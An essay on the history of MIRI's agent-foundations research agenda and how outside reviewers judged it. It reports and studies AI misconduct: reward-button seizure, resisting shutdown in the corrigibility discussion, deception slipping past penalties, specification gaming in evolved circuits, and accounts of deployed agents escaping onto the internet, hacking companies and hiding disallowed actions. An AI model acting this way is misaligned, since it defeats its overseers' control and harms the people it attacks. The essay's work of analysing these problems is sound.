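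That isn't true of every hard problem in AI. In 2015 nobody could build a machine that reliably answered questions about pictures, but researchers did know a brute-force solution, meaning a program that would do the job given unlimited computing power, however impractical it is to run. The method comes from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that maximises reward in an environment it doesn't know. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is simply a number. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the observations and rewards come from. It throws out the programs that don't fit what has happened so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In simplified form, the value of a plan p is

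V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, p)

where the sum runs over all the remaining programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, p) is the total reward that q outputs if the agent follows the plan. A program that is ten bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and calculates again. Hutter's full formula also lets later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way.

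No computer can calculate this exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", and according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), even the approximations are still impractical. But AIXI does define what a solution would be. For questions about pictures, Soares imagined an "indestructible box" that displays a picture and a question about it, then scores the answer. AIXI's method would get very good at producing high scores. It would need no information about how its hypotheses work inside, because each of them outputs a score. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan would very likely be to open it and set the score to the maximum.

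A machine built to make diamonds has no ready-made score to maximise. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the machine seemed to be making diamonds, but the machine would then be maximising button presses, and it might do best by seizing the button. Soares added that a human supervisor won't always be able to judge the actions of a much more intelligent system. The machine therefore has to judge plans by how much diamond would result. To do that, it must build a model of the world that represents carbon atoms and the bonds between them, predict how each plan would change the world, and measure the diamond in each predicted future.

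AIXI's method fails here because its hypotheses are opaque programs. One of them might simulate the universe perfectly, but it would have no labelled parts, so neither the programmers nor the agent could find the carbon in it. The machine needs a world-model that it can inspect, and Soares wrote that nobody knew how to build one even by brute force.

Suppose the programmers do manage to point to the carbon atoms in an early model. The machine then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and moves to a better model that has no entry for carbon atoms, so its goal no longer refers to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already explained that an agent whose goal is defined in one model of the world can't evaluate outcomes in a new model unless it translates the goal. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own perceptions avoids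 this problem, but then the agent is again pursuing a proxy. People seem to go on meaning roughly the same thing by "diamond" as they learn about rocks, then atoms, then quantum fields, but Soares did not know how to formalise what they do.

Researchers had made at least one attempt. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed defining an agent's goals over a model that it learns, with specifications that would match the right objects in the model. This would suit the diamond machine, but someone would still have to do the hard part, which is writing a description of diamond that keeps matching as the physics in the model changes.

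### Radios, chess and probability

Soares cited an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), to show that powerful searches find unexpected solutions. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best-scoring designs, to wire ten transistors into a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz. According to Soares, the algorithm's solution avoided the board's built-in capacitors and used the circuit tracks as a radio, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer.

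He was wrong about the capacitors, since the purpose of the experiment was to do without them. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. The radios were circuits that scored well without oscillating stably. Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so the scoring formula also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. Some circuits earned a good score by amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, because those signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling.

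The corrected story fits Soares's argument at least as well. The experimenters got what they had rewarded instead of what they wanted, which is close to his fourth claim. The story also supports his warning against relying on simulated tests. Simulated versions of the successful circuits failed to oscillate, and some of the real ones stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation's designers include only what they think is relevant. But they caught the false oscillators by connecting an oscilloscope, so a simple test on the real hardware was enough. Soares's argument requires that a superintelligent system would pass such a test anyway, or do its damage first.

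His other precedents were cases where theory came before practice. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while moves in chess do not. Poe was right that the automaton was a hoax, but wrong that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching the tree of possible games, given far more time than any real computer has. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in the 1990s, relied on shortcuts, but Soares argued that nobody with only Poe's concepts could have begun to write it. He also cited Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability a formal basis after hundreds of years of paradoxes, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation that proved useful once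 computers existed.

Soares also noted that DeepMind's founders had named Shane Legg's thesis, which builds on AIXI, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. Legg was a founder himself, so the endorsement was not fully independent.

Soares called this a "historical track record", but every case in it is a success, and he didn't count the failures. His own account of probability includes centuries of them. A patron who paid for work on its foundations at a random point in those centuries would probably have got a paradox. Practice also often comes before theory. Steam engines worked for over a century before anyone had a science of thermodynamics, and Soares himself observed that deep learning was succeeding without a good explanation. His examples show that foundational work can prove useful decades later, but not how often it does, or whether MIRI had picked the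 right foundations. He could make a better argument without the track record. Advanced AI could end the world and an exploding steam engine couldn't, so theory is worth attempting first even if it is unlikely to succeed.

### The argument on LessWrong

Soares also posted the essay on LessWrong, as So8res (2015), where Jacob Cannell, who had written there about the brain as a learning machine, raised several objections. Cannell thought Soares wanted exact solutions in a field that relies on approximations, and he compared it to computer graphics, where nobody proves that a new technique beats an old one. He also suspected that unlimited computing power makes the problem harder, because researchers are then tempted to imagine an agent that predicts the distant future in full, with too many possibilities for anyone to say how to value them. He contrasted this with children, who start with a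 small model of the world and simple values, and develop both together.

Soares answered that he wasn't looking for exact solutions, and that anyone with too much computing power "can always just... not use it". He also rejected the idea that the lack of exact solutions leaves only complicated heuristics. He argued that people could have said the same in the 1970s, when they were building expert systems that applied ad hoc rules to databases. Then Judea Pearl and others formalised probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of those rules. Soares believed that AI was still missing tools of that importance. Cannell replied that Pearl's models took over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were finally replacing expert systems almost everywhere. Cannell was right about neural networks, but he understated the role of probabilistic methods, which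 had dominated speech recognition since the 1980s.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, made what is probably the best objection in the thread, and Soares did not reply to it. Sotala argued that even if assuming unlimited computing power doesn't make a problem harder, it can draw attention to the wrong problem. AIXI has enough computing power to use a single true model of the world, so researchers who start from it ask what happens when carbon atoms drop out of that model. A real system will switch between many models, some coarse and some detailed, and its builders have to keep the concept of carbon connected across all of them. Sotala expected that anyone building general AI would have to solve this, whether or not they were concerned about safety, and that experimental machine learning was the best way to do it. If so, the diamond problem fails Soares's own requirement that a problem be uncrowded.

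Cannell also asked why researchers couldn't test for safety early, on a hundred childlike AIs, and keep propagating the safest designs. Soares endorsed the answer of a user, eli_sennesh, who wanted safety guarantees that remain strong as a system gains resources. Another user, Manfred, pointed out that an AI that still depends on people has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour proves little. Cannell proposed testing AIs in simulations without their knowledge. The designers would then have to anticipate everything that matters, which is the weakness Bird and Layzell described.

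Cannell also thought that Soares underestimated how much researchers understood, and that the people capable of building advanced AI knew what they were doing. David Krueger replied that they understood the methods for finding solutions but not the solutions themselves, and that safety depends on the solutions.

This disagreement was clearest when Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a machine model the world at many levels. He expected the programmer to describe a system that would obviously do this reliably. He wondered whether Cannell expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell did expect neural networks, but he thought their builders would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing".

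By late 2026 the big neural net is by far the best description. General-purpose models now solve major open problems in mathematics, which makes the first of the four claims hard to deny and the second much easier to believe. The fourth needs restating, because companies train these models instead of writing out their behaviour. The computer still executes its code exactly, but nobody can read the model's goals in that code. Models often do what people intend without anyone having programmed the intention in, but they don't do so reliably. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to understand the mechanisms of such networks fully. This has proved difficult, and the team has now turned towards safety work that should be useful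 sooner. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text, a partial version of the inspection the diamond machine needed. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more hopeful. Its working hypothesis is that researchers can already understand most of the neurons in even the largest models.

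## What was in the technical agenda, and how was it judged?

Nate Soares and Benja (later Benya) Fallenstein wrote the agenda that these donations paid for. They released it on 23 December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI later changed the title, which Malo Bourgon explained was to make clear that the agenda was one of several approaches to alignment. By then MIRI also had a machine-learning agenda, which included ways to limit how much effort a system puts into a decision and how much it changes the world, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016).

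The retitled agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), covers three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to keep it cooperative while people correct their mistakes, and how to specify good goals. Most of the agenda is about the first question, because Soares and Fallenstein saw the most problems there that someone could start on immediately.

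The technical agenda chose problems much as Soares later described in "MIRI's Approach", but also required the work to help with aligned systems in particular. It acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory. It replied that someone might well build a superintelligent system out of poorly understood tricks, but would be unlikely to make it safe that way.

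### Reliable agents

The agenda divides reliability into four topics. Work on realistic world-models starts from a gap in AIXI, where the agent sits outside the world and only exchanges data with it. A real machine is part of the world it is predicting, and should allow for events such as being dropped. Its hypotheses therefore have to describe worlds that contain the machine, and nobody knew how to define the set of such worlds or how to weight them. The diamond machine's trouble finding carbon in its world-model also belongs to this topic.

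The example for decision theory is a prisoner's dilemma between a program and an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, because neither program can affect the other, and defects because that pays $1 more whatever the copy does. Both programs therefore get $1, although identical programs would always make the same move and could have had $2 each by cooperating. To do better, a program has to work out what would happen if its own code gave a different output from the one it actually gives. This is harder when the opponent is only nearly a copy, such as the same algorithm in another programming language, or a program that makes the same move 98% of the time.

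To illustrate logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated chain of ramps and levers. Someone drops a ball in at the top, and it comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory handles doubt about which machine is in the box. But a person can know exactly how the machine works and still not have had time to figure out where the ball will go, and the theory assumes that this never happens.

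Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the problem of trusting a reasoner more capable than oneself. A program that designs a smarter successor can't check the successor's every move in advance, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. If the program relies on formal proof, it also can't prove the successor sound by proving that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

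### Correctable agents and good goals

The second part of the agenda covers tolerance of human error, chiefly corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The standard toy problem is a shutdown button. An agent that values finishing its work at 10 and being shut down at 0 will try to stop anyone from pressing the button. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 20, it will try to get the button pressed. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed adjusting the values so that the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Soares and Fallenstein called this a partial solution, because although an indifferent agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown, it has no reason to keep the button working either.

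A penalty for deceiving people doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives the agent a reason to look for deceptions that the penalty's definition of deception misses. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive, but did not know how to describe one formally.

The third part, value specification, is about how a machine could learn what people want. Suppose programmers label many scenes of happy people "good" and many of suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits these examples may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, so the machine might fill the world with smiling animatronic dolls. One proposal was to have the machine detect what its examples leave open and ask about it. It would also need a way to tell which questions matter, since people care whether the figures are really human but not whether there is a breeze.

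### MIRI's own grades

Bourgon's review of 2015 compared the year's progress on each topic with what MIRI had expected.

| Area | Expected progress | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and realistic world-models | Modest | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited |

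MIRI set these expectations and graded its own work, so the grades are most useful for comparing areas. Value specification had been a low priority and corrigibility a medium one. Bourgon wrote that the poor result on corrigibility might mean it was less tractable than MIRI had thought, or that it would have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty.

### Logical uncertainty in numbers

The biggest advance of the year was a clearer statement of what a theory of logical uncertainty has to do. Suppose a program will print a single digit, and you don't have time to run it. The digit can't be both 3 and 7, so your probabilities for those two outcomes should add up to at most 1. If you gave each 60%, a bookmaker could sell you a ticket on each for 60 cents, and you would have paid $1.20 for tickets that return at most $1 in total.

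A reasoner should also learn from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it should expect each digit about 10% of the time, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. Having probabilities that add up correctly doesn't guarantee this. Someone who gives the next digit of pi a 50% chance of being 3 and a 50% chance of being 7 has probabilities that add up to 1, but has ignored what the earlier digits show.

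MIRI developed one algorithm for each demand. The first made its probabilities respect the logical relationships between claims as it found proofs of them. But a distant digit of pi has no simple proved connection to the earlier ones, so the algorithm had no means of moving the probability of each possible value towards 10%. The second looked for the method that had best predicted similar claims in the past. It assessed each series of claims separately, so its answers about different series could be inconsistent. Bourgon reported that the two approaches seemed incompatible.

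*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released in September 2016, met both demands with a single condition. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a ticket on a claim pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true. The condition is that no efficient program trading at those prices can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

If the prices of "3" and "7" kept adding up to $1.20, a trader could sell both every time and gain at least 20 cents. If the price of "the next digit of pi is 7" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could keep selling those tickets, pay out on about a tenth of them and make an average of 40 cents per ticket. Prices that no trader can exploit must therefore be free of both errors in the long run. Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave a brute-force algorithm that produces such prices, but it is much too slow to use and doesn't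 guarantee that the probabilities will be good by a particular date.

### Cooperation by proof

Andrew Critch's main result of 2015 concerns the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code before they move. A program can't just simulate its opponent, because the opponent may be simulating it, and then neither would finish. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and several MIRI researchers had studied a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can take advantage of it.

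When two such programs meet, each seems unable to cooperate until the other does. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 resolves this problem. If a formal system can prove the statement "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself. If the claim that both programs cooperate were provable, both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate, so the claim would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the claim. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

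This argument assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. Critch studied programs that consider only proofs of at most k symbols. It isn't obvious that the argument still works for them, because the proof has to fit within a limit that it also refers to. But writing the number k takes only as many symbols as k has digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit and fits once k is large enough. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case and used it to show that a wide range of limited programs can cooperate without being exploitable.

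Bourgon wrote that MIRI had already expected this but found the confirmation useful. The result is elegant and applies to programs that could exist, but they must be able to read each other's code and prove things about it, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Most donors could not judge work like this, and Open Philanthropy also found it difficult. In 2016 it organised the most thorough outside review that MIRI's research had received. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflection. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the papers among themselves, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the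 agenda and its relevance to safety.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly little progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda was unlikely to reduce the risk much compared with other research it could fund. Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who used a theorem prover to construct an endless chain of reasoners, each trusting the next as long as none can put off a task forever. Overall, the advisers thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years.

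They agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has passed, and the most capable systems are all built with deep learning.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It recommended $500,000 despite its "strong reservations". It was unsure of its verdict because so few people were qualified to judge, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem, which went back to at least 2001, and to pay for the time senior staff had spent on the review. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

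The choice of papers limits what the review can show. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano had co-written. The reviewers therefore did not assess "reflective oracles", a device that Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano developed so that equally powerful agents can reason about each other without paradox. They also reviewed no work on decision theory or corrigibility. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work, but had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

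MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. The reviewers were unimpressed, but this barely supports MIRI's case, since weak research would have got the same reception.

### A donor's defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford-trained mathematician active in effective altruism, first donated to MIRI at the end of 2016. He largely shared Open Philanthropy's doubts about the direction of the research, but called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He argued that much of the work in a new field is finding a precise way to state the problem, and that the solution may be easy after that. He was also impressed by reflective oracles, which provide a foundation for classical game theory.

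Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about this too. One had asked why the central definition in a paper on logical uncertainty was the right one, and had complained that the paper ignored how much computation would be needed. Cotton-Barratt conceded that he "hadn't quite done my homework" here. They still disagreed about how far to trust researchers who can't explain themselves well. He gave MIRI some credit because he had once thought decision theory was irrelevant to AI safety, and had changed his mind after its staff failed for over a year to explain its relevance to him.

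His argument about money depended less on the quality of the papers. Machine learning safety research was growing quickly and lacked people, while MIRI needed money and had just missed its fundraising target. Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, commented that he had donated to MIRI that year for very similar reasons.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published an assessment of "highly reliable agent design", the first part of the agenda. He thought the best argument for it was that if people build advanced AI without really understanding how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, some of which could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory. But he put only about a 20% chance on a mature version of MIRI's theory significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if little other alignment research were done. He lowered this to about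 10% after taking other research into account.

One reason was that he couldn't find a case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning, even AIXI, the obvious candidate, had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about this part of the agenda, although several had taken up corrigibility and value specification, the areas where MIRI itself had made the least progress. He also thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A rough idea of what people want is enough for such a system to infer that it should ask before doing something drastic.

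Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it had combined ideas that researchers were already using, so it had little to add. He preferred to point to the influence of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. He also softened the argument that Dewey had attributed to MIRI, saying that a serious design flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work or was obviously misaligned, and only sometimes a catastrophe. He said MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any realistic system has to reason under it, so understanding it should help with many kinds of failure.

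Both were guessing what advanced AI would look like, and Dewey guessed better. Companies now train their models on human writing and human feedback, and *Logical Induction* plays no visible part in that training. Dewey's alternative hasn't proved reliable, though. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounted how OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet in the spring and were hacking other companies by July. This supports MIRI's view of the danger more than its choice of remedy, since no one has shown that the agenda's theorems would have prevented the escape or the hacking.

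Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size to test whether the approach could work. Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million, based largely on one anonymous expert's very favourable review of *Logical Induction*. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Open Philanthropy had given a much shorter explanation for a much larger grant, and that a panel should have made the judgement. Open Philanthropy said it did not have permission to share the expert's reasoning. Its gifts now total $15,925,143, the largest sum among recent donors in MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

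### MIRI changes course

By 2017 MIRI was moving its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy kind of alignment research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer research had "largely failed"; he was not judging the 2014 agenda. MIRI (2024) told supporters that it then cut back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. In January 2024 it put policy and communications ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

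In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team was leaving to continue as independent researchers (MIRI 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky, who had backed the team, had become pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. This judgment about timing is the closest MIRI's leaders have come to a verdict on the agenda. They did not say that its problems were the wrong ones to work on.

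Other people continue to work on the agenda's problems. Vanessa Kosoy's work on logical uncertainty as a MIRI research associate was among the five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed. She later developed a separate research programme on the mathematics of learning agents. In December 2025, MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research, but its research budget went mostly to governance, including how to monitor the computing power behind advanced AI and what an international agreement to halt the race to build it should contain.

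In autumn 2026 MIRI published a policy statement by Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf. Scher wrote that policymakers had only recently learned of a danger MIRI had been warning about for more than two decades.
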